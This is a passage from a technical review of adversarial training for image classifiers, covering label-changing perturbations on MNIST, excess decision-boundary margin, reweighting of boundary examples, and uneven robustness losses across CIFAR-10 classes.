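At a budget of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, 21% of the automated alterations and 26% of the manual ones succeeded. At 0.4, the success rates were 37% and 88%. The algorithm missed many possible class changes at the larger budget, so its success rate underestimates how many digits can change class.

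One test used a published network proven to classify 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The network gave the original label to 96% of the automatically altered images at that limit. Its labels matched the human labels on 60% of those images according to the paper's introduction, and 63% according to its results section. On the manually altered images, they matched 12% of the time.

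These low figures mostly reflect how often the alterations changed the label people gave. A network that never changed its answer would agree with them on about 63% of the automated images (100 − 37) and 12% of the manual ones (100 − 88). But the guarantee makes such errors unavoidable. If a network is certified on a share $c$ of the digits and people change their label on a share $s$, it must be wrong on at least $s + c - 1$ of the altered images. With $s = 0.88$ and $c = 0.87$, that is 75%, assuming that the digits altered by hand are typical. The proof of 87% robust accuracy is correct, but it uses the digits' original labels.

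### More robust networks make more of these errors

The table shows how often two networks agreed with people on automatically altered images whose human label had changed. One network was adversarially trained using PGD with a budget of 0.3, and both had 99% accuracy on clean images.

| Allowed alteration | Agreement, normal training | Agreement, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 33% | 0% |
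| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 51% | 16% |
| A few pixels (about 26 on average), by any amount | 80% | 56% |

The first two rows are based on only about 21 and 37 images, and the normally trained network also missed many of the class changes. But Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often a network agreed with people on the altered digits.

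Robustness and invariance also extended over different distances. A network trained with a budget of 0.3 was 92% accurate under a PGD attack of that size, but only 7% accurate under an attack of 0.4. Yet a network trained with a budget of 0.2 made more invariance errors than a normal one on digits altered by 0.3 or more. One would expect this if adversarial training flattened the scores beyond the box it trains on, although Tramèr and colleagues did not measure slopes.

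Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found a similar effect with their own networks. On 100 of the digits that the earlier team had altered by hand, the networks' agreement with people fell from 80.0% after normal training to 57.9% after adversarial training. This confirms the effect of training but isn't an independent check of the images, since the digits and their labels came from the earlier study.

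A network can ignore changes that alter the true class and still do well on the test set. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with "overly robust" features, which predict the label within a dataset, even under large perturbations, but do not define the class. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict the digit 8 and is robust to changes of 0.4, but having many bright pixels does not make a digit an 8.

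In a simplified version of their model, the true class is the sign of a feature $x_1$, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, $x_2$, is +1 or −1 and matches the class in 99% of the dataset but only about half the time elsewhere. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ has 99% clean accuracy, and the same robust accuracy at a budget of 0.99. But changing $x_1$ by more than 0.5 can reverse the true class without affecting the classifier's answer. Clean accuracy does not reveal this fault, because $x_2$ matches the class just as often in the test set.

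### Why the dataset still looks well separated

A change within 0.3 may alter an MNIST digit's class, even though the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues measured between training digits of different classes was 0.737. That measurement doesn't cover altered digits, which are not in the dataset. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black (0) or white (1), so two digits of different classes usually differ by almost 1 wherever one has a stroke and the other doesn't. An altered digit can contain greys, so if someone closes the open side of a 3 with a stroke of brightness 0.3, people may see an 8. The new image is 0.3 from the original 3 and 0.7 from the same 8 drawn in pure white, while the 3 and the white 8 are 1 apart.

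Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that would not detect this stroke. It rounds each pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5 and classifies the result. On purely black and white digits, no change of less than 0.5 affects its output, so its robust accuracy is as high as its clean accuracy. Rounding solved Nakkiran's artificial problem, but here it also erases grey strokes that people use to recognize the digit.

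At this budget, the separation theorem therefore holds for the digits in MNIST but not for all images that people can recognize as digits. Collecting more data of the same kind might not reveal the difference, because MNIST digits are centered, straightened and nearly black and white. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large version of the dataset might not contain their altered images.

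### Smaller budgets and color images

Budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 on MNIST are about 77 and 102 brightness levels out of 255, while the usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8. The MNIST results, which used images built to change class, are therefore weak evidence of how often changes to an image alter its true class during ordinary training on photographs.

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) judge from example images that CIFAR-10 pictures keep their class at a perturbation budget of 8/255, some partly change class at 16/255, and many change completely at 32/255. Low-contrast pictures change at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones, which is another reason no single budget suits every image.

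In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used a robust network to alter photographs from nine broad classes, then showed each one to people for a fifth of a second. With changes of up to 30 in $\ell_2$ length, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original class. A change of length 30, spread evenly, is about 20 brightness levels per pixel value. This limit is ten times the one used to train the network, so the result does not show that training itself included class changes.

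*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives the strongest evidence at the usual budget of 8/255. Its best CIFAR-10 network had 93.7% clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it already got wrong without the attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labeled the altered images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 of the images were not valid. In 39% of these, about 284, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Most of the rest were ambiguous.

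The network made no invariance errors on those 284 images, because its answer changed along with the human one, but the benchmark counted this as a failure. A network with perfect robust accuracy would have had to keep the original label on all of them, even though people now saw something else. These images make up less than 3% of the test set, and the figure is only a rough estimate because the raters were a few members of the research team. Still, it suggests that a change of 8/255 can be large enough to alter an image's class.

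Networks trained without adversarial examples can also be excessively invariant. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) altered ImageNet photographs step by step in directions that left the network's confidence almost unchanged. They could make a goose look like a Scottish terrier while the network still classified it as a goose with high confidence. This worked on both normally and adversarially trained networks, with changes far larger than the perturbation limits usually used in adversarial training.

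### Training that allows the class to change

If conflicting labels lower clean accuracy, relaxing them should recover some of it. Addepalli and colleagues tested this at a budget of 16/255. With PGD training, raising the budget from the usual 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy from 81.1% to 64.9%. They attribute the drop to images such as a frog altered to look partly like a deer, which the model must still label "frog".

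Their method alternates between two kinds of altered image. The first stays visually close to the original, according to a learned measure of how similar images look to people, and the network is trained to keep its answer. The second may start to resemble another class, so the network is trained to match a mixture of its output on the original and its output on a more strongly altered copy, which means the answer may change partway. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 80.2% clean accuracy at the larger budget, compared with 71.6% for TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation.

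Most of that gain seems to come from other changes to the training. When Addepalli and colleagues kept those changes but removed the similarity measure and the mixed targets, clean accuracy was still 77.2%. The two removed parts, which deal with class changes, therefore added about three points. Removing them also raised robust accuracy at 16/255 from 22.7% to 24.9%, so some of those three points may have come from giving up robustness.

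Rauter and colleagues instead trained on digits that had been altered enough to change class. The algorithm's labels for these digits were unreliable, and retraining a normal network with these labels reduced its clean accuracy to 7.9%, so ten people relabeled 500 digits. Compared with adversarial training alone, training on the relabeled digits and ordinary adversarial examples together raised agreement with people from 57.9% to 71.0% but lowered robust accuracy from 88.9% to 79.0%. The network therefore made fewer invariance errors but more sensitivity errors. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 96.2% to 96.0%. Results fluctuated a lot during training, so small differences mean little.

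Another approach is to replace the budget itself. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, measure a change by how far it moves an image toward another class:

$$d(x,\delta) = \max_{u}\; \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle,\,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

Here $u$ is a direction that leads to another class, $\langle \delta, u\rangle$ is how far the change $\delta$ moves the image in that direction, and $g(x,u)$ is how far the image can move that way before its true class changes. A change that reaches the class boundary scores at least 1, and one at right angles to all such directions scores 0. Blur or noise can therefore be large and still count as safe. Nobody knows the true boundary, so in practice the directions come from training images of other classes. On MNIST, those images made the classes look farther apart than they are.

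Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, change the definition of robustness instead. They study networks that classify the nodes of a graph, where an attacker adds or removes links. They use artificial graphs whose generating process is known, so they can calculate when these changes alter a node's most likely class. All the networks they tested kept the same prediction beyond that point. Giving the networks access to the known labels of other nodes reduced this excess robustness without lowering test accuracy.

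They also prove that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness disappears for a newly added node if robustness only requires a classifier to keep its prediction while the most likely class stays the same. The Bayes classifier achieves both because it always picks the most likely class, but training on a finite graph may not find it.

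## Does adversarial training move the decision boundary too far?

Adversarial training can leave the decision boundary farther from an image along some directions than the perturbation budget requires. The extra distance may lower accuracy without making the network more robust. Methods that pull the boundary back, or that use weaker attacks on the most vulnerable training images, usually recover only one or two of the eight to twenty percentage points of clean accuracy lost, and they sometimes reduce robustness. The experiments also don't measure whether the images involved are close to another class.

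### Margin that robustness does not need

If the decision boundary is more than ε away from an image in every direction, no attack within the budget ε can change the network's prediction. Any extra distance has no effect on robust accuracy at that budget. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training increases the margin along certain adversarial directions by more than is needed for robustness. They argue that this excess margin lowers accuracy.

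The margin in earlier sections was the distance to the nearest point of the boundary in any direction. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, build on this finding and define the margin along a single direction $v$:

$$m(x,v) = \min\{|a| : x + av \text{ lies on the decision boundary}\}$$

They take $v$ from a PGD attack on the image and scale it to length one. An image's margin can be small along one direction and very large along another. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Tramèr and colleagues resisted most attacks at its training budget but very few at a slightly larger one. So for most digits, the nearest part of the boundary was just outside the budget, and any much larger margin must have been along other directions.

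*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) reports that adversarial training greatly increased margins along high-frequency directions, where a change alternates quickly from pixel to pixel. The extra margin was not needed to stop within-budget attacks restricted to those directions, because the ordinary network's margins there were already much larger than the training perturbations.

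It is less clear how a surplus margin would cause errors. On CIFAR-10, every test image differs from every training image of another class by at least 56 brightness levels in some pixel value. A network could therefore give the same answer everywhere within 20 levels of each training image, instead of the usual 8, without including any test image of another class. Any harm has to be indirect, and it may arise because one set of weights determines the whole boundary. Moving the boundary away from a training image of a cat may also move it past an image of a dog elsewhere.

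*Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) states that if training overestimates how much margin an image can have, accuracy on unaltered training images may stay the same while accuracy on new images falls. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues fits this pattern because it made almost all its errors on new images, but most other explanations of poor generalization would also fit that result.

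Surplus margin and flattening are different problems. If a score along a line is $s(t) = k(t-b)$, then $b$ sets the boundary's position and $k$ sets the score's steepness, and either can change without the other. *Bridged Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that PGD training and TRADES produce similar robustness, but their margins differ greatly, as does how much their outputs change under attack. A misplaced boundary could therefore account for lost accuracy even if flattening did no harm.

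### Pulling the boundary back with a helper example

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds another altered image to the pair that TRADES uses. If $x_{adv}$ is the attacked copy of $x$, the helper example goes twice as far in the same direction:

$$x_{help} = x + 2(x_{adv} - x)$$

Its label comes from an ordinary network that has trained only on unaltered images. HAT asks that network to classify $x_{adv}$ and gives the answer to the helper as its label. The label is often wrong, because small changes fool ordinary networks easily, and the method relies on this. Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, write the whole objective for one image as

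$$L(f(x), y) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x), f(x_{adv})\big) + \gamma\, L\big(f(x_{help}),\, \hat y_{ord}(x_{adv})\big)$$

where $\hat y_{ord}$ is the ordinary network's answer. The first two terms are those of TRADES, and γ sets the weight of the helper.

The attacked copy of a cat photograph is 8 brightness levels from the original, and the helper is 16 levels away in the same direction. Suppose the ordinary network's boundary is 2 levels away in that direction, so it classifies the attacked copy as a dog, and the robust network's boundary has moved out to 20. The helper has the label "dog" but is on the cat side of the robust network's boundary, so it has a high loss.

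If the score for "dog" minus the score for "cat" rises by 0.25 per level, the logistic loss is 0.05 on the attacked copy, which should remain a cat, and 1.31 on the helper. Moving the boundary in to 12 makes both losses 0.31 and minimizes their sum. The network still resists the attack at 8, but its margin along this line has fallen from 20 to 12. With a quarter of the weight on the helper, the best boundary would be just under 16. (This replaces the TRADES stability term with an ordinary loss on the attacked copy, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

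HAT can also push the boundary outward. If the ordinary network correctly classifies the attacked copy as a cat, the helper keeps the label "cat", and the robust network is trained to give that answer out to 16.

The helper changes the slope of the scores as well as the position of the boundary. The network has to classify the image as "cat" at 8 and "dog" at 16, so the score must change sign between those levels, and a steeper score lowers both losses. HAT could therefore improve results because the boundary had been too far away, because the scores had been too flat, or both.

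In Yang, Kong and Kim's comparison, which averaged three runs of a wide 34-layer network, HAT reached 87.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 54.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 85.9% and 54.3% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, HAT's robust accuracy was again 0.3 points higher, but its clean accuracy was lower (60.4% versus 62.2%). Plain PGD training also reached 87.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so HAT recovered about what TRADES had lost relative to PGD training, with slightly better robust accuracy than PGD training's 54.0%. However, networks of this kind reach around 95% clean accuracy with normal training.

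The boundary also moves back and forth during training. In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) studied an artificial problem with two classes of points in a plane. They found that a network's boundary after one pass through the data left it vulnerable to attacked points from the previous pass. They therefore store old attacked examples and continue to train on them, with more weight on those the network handles badly, and report that this improves both TRADES and HAT. This suggests that a boundary can be too far from an image in one place and too close in another.

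### When an attacked image crosses over

A strong attack can carry an image well past the boundary, into a region where the network finds natural examples of another class. Training then requires different labels for examples that look alike to the network. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, call this the cross-over mixture problem. Their solution, friendly adversarial training, replaces the worst allowed image with the mildest one that the network gets wrong by at least a small amount ρ:

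$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(f(x'), y) - \min_k L(f(x'), k) \ge \rho$$

Friendly adversarial training stops PGD soon after the network's answer becomes wrong. If the boundary is 3 pixel levels from an image and PGD takes steps of 2, the answer changes at 4, and the search can stop there instead of continuing to the limit of 8. The setting τ is the number of extra steps allowed, so τ = 1 would take the image to 6. As the network becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to fool it, so the training attacks become stronger without any change to the settings. An image that PGD fails to push over the boundary still gets the full attack.

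On CIFAR-10, the mixing takes place in learned features. Cross-over can't happen in pixels at the usual perturbation budget, because images of different classes are too far apart. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a small eight-layer network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the output of its seventh layer in two dimensions. Unaltered images of the two classes formed separate groups. The classes mixed heavily after 20 steps of PGD, but much less when PGD stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image.

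This resembles the earlier example of overlapping ranges on a line, except that the features overlap instead of the pixels. The plots would differ somewhat in any case, because an attack that stops at the boundary can't go far beyond it. They also don't show whether the images that crossed over had started near the other class. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report competitive robustness and better clean accuracy than standard adversarial training, so full-strength attacks on every image seem unnecessary.

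Liang and colleagues choose a different budget for each group of images. They estimate each image's margin in an adversarially trained network with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the nearby boundary as flat and moves the image just past it. Images that the network misclassifies get a budget of zero. Among the correctly classified images, the 40% with the smallest margins get their group's largest margin as their budget, the next 30% get their group's average margin, and the 30% with the largest margins get their group's smallest margin.

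This method may not reduce the attacks on boundary examples by much. In the PGD-trained ResNet-18 from the first section, about 44% of correctly classified test images had a margin below 8/255. If Liang and colleagues' network is similar, the 40% of images with the smallest margins get close to the usual budget, and most of the others get a larger one. The method also trains the network to match the scores of a second network trained with a smaller budget of 6/255. Any gain in clean accuracy could come from this teacher, from sparing the misclassified images, or from the individual budgets.

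### More weight or less for boundary examples?

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training should concentrate on boundary examples or treat them more leniently. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which introduces GAIRAT, argues for concentrating on them. It reasons that making a network's output smooth around every image uses so much of the network's capacity that the rest should go to the images most in need of protection. After 100 passes through CIFAR-10, even large networks still made errors on attacked training images, and with a perturbation budget of 16/255 they also made errors on unaltered ones.

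Network capacity may not be the limit, though, because Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues trained a network with access to the test images, and it fitted attacked images almost perfectly. A network may need longer training instead of more parameters.

GAIRAT estimates margin by counting the PGD steps κ, out of at most $K$, before the network's answer becomes wrong. One of its formulas for an image's weight is

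$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\!\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

With $K = 10$ and λ = 0, an image that fails after three steps has a weight of 0.98, and one that fails after seven has a weight of 0.02. Step counts are a coarse measure, since all images that survive ten steps get the same value. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces MAIL, which also weights images by closeness but calculates it from the network's output probabilities.

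In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) set each image's attack budget equal to its current margin, the distance from the image to the decision boundary, so images near the boundary get small budgets. They attack each image with the smallest change that succeeds, and show that lowering the loss at that point increases the margin. According to Ding and colleagues, training with a fixed budget maximizes either a lower or an upper bound on the margin, and raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the margin itself grows.

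The table shows results that Wang and colleagues gathered for their 2026 paper. The network is PreActResNet-18, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack. The baseline is PGD training with weights averaged from different points in training.

| Method | Treatment of boundary examples | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Same as others | 83.5% | 49.9% | 57.3% | 25.8% |
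| GAIRAT | More weight | 78.7% | 37.7% | 52.0% | 19.8% |
| MAIL | More weight | 79.5% | 39.6% | 46.5% | 16.7% |
| MMA | Weaker attack | 85.5% | 37.2% | 60.6% | 18.4% |

MMA gained two to three points of clean accuracy but lost much more than that in robustness. GAIRAT and MAIL lost on both measures. These figures come from several papers with different training setups, so only the large differences are informative. For MAIL on CIFAR-100, another table in the source paper gives 60.7% clean accuracy with a plain ResNet-18. That is 14 points higher than the figure here, which is too large a gap for such similar networks.

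The comparison by Yang, Kong and Kim is better controlled, and it shows why GAIRAT once looked successful. On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 67.3%, compared with 57.5% for standard PGD training. Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT's accuracy fell to 46.4%, while that of standard training fell only to 54.0%. Much of GAIRAT's apparent robustness was therefore due to the weakness of the PGD test attack. Its clean accuracy was also lower, at 85.4% compared with 87.0%.

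Extra weight on vulnerable images can still help if it enters the objective differently. Yang, Kong and Kim multiply the stability term of TRADES by $1-p_y(x_{adv})$, which is largest when the network gives the true class a low probability under attack. Of the six methods they compared, theirs had the highest clean and robust accuracy on both CIFAR datasets, with 87.7% and 55.2% respectively on CIFAR-10. It also uses label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others, so the weighting may not account for all of the improvement. But the result shows that a method that gives vulnerable images more weight doesn't have to lower clean accuracy.

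### Do the remaining failures have flatter scores?

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) tested the common assumption that attacks still succeed on some images because training has not made the network's scores stable enough on them. Using ResNet-18, Wang and Liu measured the squared change in the scores between each CIFAR-10 image and its altered copy. In an ordinary network under random noise, the scores changed more on images the network got wrong with the noise added than on those it got right. After adversarial training, and under a 20-step PGD attack, the scores instead changed less on the images where the attack succeeded than on those where it failed.

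Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training makes the network too stable on these images. The network learns to ignore the perturbation instead of using it to place the boundary better. Their result is some of the more direct evidence for the flattening hypothesis, because a prediction that flips after a small change in scores must have had a small logit gap.

Selection could also produce this pattern. An image with a logit gap of 6 is still classified correctly after the gap falls by 3, while one with a gap of 1 is misclassified after a fall of just over 1. Sorting images by whether the attack succeeded therefore puts those with small gaps in the failure group, along with images that the network already got wrong without an attack. If the scores of uncertain images are also smaller overall, their changes will tend to be smaller too. Dividing the change by the logit gap, as in the scale-free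 measure described earlier, would help separate these explanations.

This result is compatible with Li and Spratling's finding that the loss rose most on the most vulnerable training images. The slope of the loss depends on the network's confidence as well as the slope of the gap between class scores, so the loss can be steepest where the scores are flattest. With two classes, for example, a gap slope of 1 at 50% confidence gives a loss slope of 0.5, while a gap slope of 3 at 95% confidence gives only 0.15.

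### Weakening the attack on boundary examples

In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested the treatment of boundary examples more directly by changing it for one group of images at a time. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes using PGD with ε = 8/255, but left misclassified images unaltered. Boundary examples were again the correctly classified images that an attack of ε/10, or 0.8/255, could make the model misclassify. In separate runs, Wang and colleagues reduced the perturbation to 0.8/255 or to zero, either for the boundary examples or for the other correctly classified images.

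Weakening the attack on boundary examples hardly changed robust accuracy, and it raised clean accuracy when the attack strength was chosen well. Weakening the attack on the other examples sharply reduced robustness. Wang and colleagues infer that full-strength perturbations of boundary examples teach the network little that generalizes to new images, and mostly complicate the boundary.

The difference could also be due to the sizes of the groups, which the paper does not report. It presents the results only as curves, without the underlying values. The group sizes can be roughly estimated from the PGD-trained ResNet-18 described earlier, in which 36% of test images were correctly classified but had a margin below 8/255. If those margins are spread evenly, about 3.6% of all images have a margin below 0.8/255, while 79% are correctly classified and farther away. Weakening the attack on 3.6%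 of images would affect robustness less than weakening it on 79%. The proportions may differ among training images, but a fair control would weaken the attack on a random sample of the other images, equal in size to the group near the boundary.

Group size doesn't explain the gain in clean accuracy as easily. If so few images can noticeably affect it, they probably matter more than the average image. It's hard to say how much more without the group sizes and the numbers behind the curves.

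Wang and colleagues use this result in a training method called RAAT. It attacks boundary examples with a budget of 0.8/255 and other correctly classified images with the full 8/255. It also makes two randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image, attacks both and blends the results. It trains the network so that its output on the blend matches a blend, in the same proportions, of its outputs on the two unattacked copies. This encourages the output to change gradually between nearby inputs rather than abruptly.

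With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RAAT reached 83.7% clean accuracy and 47.9% robust accuracy, compared with 82.9% and 46.7% for PGD training. Wang and colleagues reran four older methods, the strongest of which reached 83.4% clean and 47.7% robust accuracy. RAAT's gains over that method, 0.3 and 0.2 points, were about as large as the reported variation between runs. With a wider network, RAAT's clean accuracy was about one point lower than the best older method's on CIFAR-100 and about two points lower on Tiny-ImageNet.

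When combined with a more elaborate training procedure, RAAT reached 82.8% clean and 51.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Among the results from other papers used for comparison, Wang and Liu's method had the best robust accuracy, at 50.8%, with 82.3% clean accuracy. RAAT's gains of 0.9 points in robust accuracy and 0.5 in clean accuracy are useful because robust accuracy improves slowly in this field. But some less robust methods had higher clean accuracy, including MMA at 85.5%.

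These gains are small compared with the accuracy lost. Normal training gives this kind of network about 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so RAAT's 0.8 points recover less than a tenth of what PGD training loses. Part of that gain comes from the blending, since Wang and colleagues found that each of the two changes helped when they tested them separately. Either full-strength attacks on boundary examples cause only a small part of the loss, or reducing them to a tenth of that strength is a poor way to recover it.

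The experiment also can't show that flattening is responsible. A weaker perturbation reduces the pressure to flatten the loss around an image, but it also moves the image less far into another class's region of feature space and lowers the image's loss, which usually reduces its influence on the weights. Any of these changes could raise clean accuracy. Applying a smoothing penalty only to boundary examples, without attacking them, would isolate the effect of flattening.

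Boundary examples are also not necessarily close to another class. Comparing the feature distance $d_h$, computed with a separate network, for boundary examples and other images would show how much the two groups overlap. If boundary examples were no closer to another class than other images are, the gain from treating them gently would be evidence about hard images in general and would not support the hypothesis about neighboring classes.

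## Do similar classes lose more accuracy than dissimilar ones?

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by many more percentage points on cats and dogs than on cars and ships. The difference is far smaller when measured in odds of an error, and part of it may arise because cats are hard to recognize for reasons other than their resemblance to dogs. Networks mostly confuse classes that resemble each other, and a class becomes easier to attack when the other classes are similar to it. But the experiments on ease of attack measured accuracy under attack, so they are weak evidence about the loss of clean accuracy.

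### Cats, dogs, cars and ships

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 both normally and with PGD at the usual budget of 8/255. The table gives their results for the two classes with the highest error after normal training and the two with the lowest. The attack succeeded against the normally trained network on every image in these four classes.

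| Class | Clean error, normal training | Clean error, PGD training | Rise (points) | Odds of error multiplied by | Robust error, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 4.2 | 82.7% |
| Dogs | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 3.3 | 66.4% |
| Cars | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 3.5 | 34.3% |
| Ships | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 1.9 | 40.8% |

(The paper's text gives 32.8% for cats instead of 34.8%, which would lower their factor from 4.2 to 3.8.)

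In percentage points, the error rate rose more than five times as much for cats as for cars, but the odds of an error grew by similar factors. Each class has 1,000 test images, and the normally trained network got only 18 of the cars wrong. If the counts are independent, the factor for cats divided by the factor for cars has a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 2.1. So these figures don't show that cats lost more than cars on the odds scale, which adjusts for how hard each class was to begin with. Cats lost more than ships on both scales.

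Two TRADES networks from the same paper show a similar pattern. They were trained with β set to 1 and 6, and a higher β gives more weight to stable output. On CIFAR-10, the higher β raised average clean error from 14.6% to 19.6% and the worst class's error from 31.2% to 39.1%. The worst class's error rose by more percentage points, but the odds of an error rose by a factor of about 1.4 in both cases. On SVHN, the odds rose by a factor of 1.3 for the worst class and 1.1 for the average, so the worst class's error rose more by either measure.

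Differences between classes look larger when accuracy is measured under attack. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) reports a gap between the best and worst CIFAR-10 class of 10.8 points on clean images before adversarial training and 52.8 points on attacked images after it, about five times as large. When both networks are tested on clean images, the gap grows about threefold, from 9.5 points to 28.7, according to figures from Xu and colleagues. Much of the gap under attack also comes from images that the network gets wrong even without an attack. These account for 29 of the 48 points by which the error rate under attack is higher for cats than for cars.

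### Why the boundary moves toward the more spread-out class

Xu and colleagues explain the uneven losses with a model of two equally common classes:

$$x \sim \begin{cases} \mathcal{N}(-\theta,\ \sigma^2 I) & \text{for class A} \\ \mathcal{N}(+\theta,\ K^2\sigma^2 I) & \text{for class B} \end{cases} \qquad \theta = (\eta,\dots,\eta), \quad K > 1$$

Class B is $K$ times as spread out as class A. The best linear classifier gives every feature the same weight, with or without an attack, so the problem reduces to choosing a cut-off $t$ on a line.

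Suppose A has its center at −3 and a standard deviation of 1, and B has its center at 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The cut-off with the fewest clean errors is the point between the centers where the two densities are equal:

$$e^{-(t+3)^2/2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-(t-3)^2/8}$$

This gives $t = -0.78$. The cut-off is farther from B's center (3.78) than from A's (2.22) because B's examples are more spread out.

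An attacker with a budget of 1 can move every A up by 1 and every B down by 1. This shifts the centers to −2 and 2, and the best cut-off is then −0.34. On unaltered inputs, this cut-off is 3.34 from B's center and 2.66 from A's. Protecting against the attack uses up a distance of 1 on each side, which leaves less of the total distance for B, the class that needs more. B's clean error rises from 3.0% to 4.7%, and A's falls from 1.3% to 0.4%.

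B loses accuracy and A gains it because the two classes differ in spread. If they had the same standard deviation, the best cut-off would stay at the midpoint and clean accuracy would not change. Closeness can't explain the different outcomes, because the distance between A and B is the same for both. Flattening plays no part either, since multiplying the score by a constant doesn't move the cut-off.

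The model also predicts that the easier class becomes more accurate, but cars and ships both lost accuracy on CIFAR-10. It may therefore explain some of the difference between classes, but not the drop in accuracy they share.

### Which classes networks confuse

Tian and colleagues counted a TRADES network's answers for the 1,000 cat images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Without an attack, it classified 710 correctly and mistook 88 for dogs, 64 for frogs, 43 for birds, 38 for deer, 15 for horses and 42 for vehicles. Under attack, it classified 262 correctly and mistook 254 for dogs. Other animals made up 86% of the wrong answers without an attack and 87% with one, although the attack made wrong answers two and a half times as common. If the wrong answers had been spread evenly over the other nine classes, other animals would have made up 56% of them.

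Ordinary networks also confuse similar classes. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that cats and dogs had the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to the features the two classes share. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into 20 groups of five, and most confusions were between classes in the same group. A network often confused one kind of person with another, but hardly ever a person with a reptile. On ImageNet, a normally trained ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one had much the same weak classes, but accuracy differed more between classes after adversarial training. Adversarial training is especially harmful to similar classes only if they account for a larger share of clean errors afterwards, and these confusion counts don't include that comparison.

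Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, argue that classes differ in robustness because some are closer in meaning than others. They drew a two-dimensional map of a normally trained ResNet-18's features, in which cats lie near dogs, birds and deer and far from cars and trucks. A separate, adversarially trained network confused cats with the same animals under attack. Using two networks avoids some circularity, but Zhi and colleagues also treat the confusion counts as a sign of semantic distance, and distances inferred from errors can't explain those errors. They also warn that such maps can distort the distances between classes.

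Having one similar class is not enough to make a class fragile. Tian and colleagues found that cars and trucks are a similar pair, much like cats and dogs, yet cars were the most robust CIFAR-10 class under every attack and training method they compared. The number of related classes may matter, since a cat has five other animal classes to resemble and a car has only three other vehicle classes.

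Classes can also be confused because their images share a background. Tian and colleagues gave groups of MNIST digits the same background color and adversarially trained a network on them. Under attack, the network mostly confused digits that shared a background. When they put white backgrounds behind the CIFAR-10 cats, the number of cats classified correctly rose from 262 to 403 under attack, but only from 710 to 742 without an attack. A change that strongly affects errors under attack can therefore have little effect on errors on clean images.

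### A thousand classes

In *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) took a normally trained ResNet-50 and trained it for ten more passes on attacked ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). Average clean error rose by 54%, from 20.9% to 32.2%. The standard deviation of the error rates across classes rose by only 14%, from 15.7 points to 17.8.

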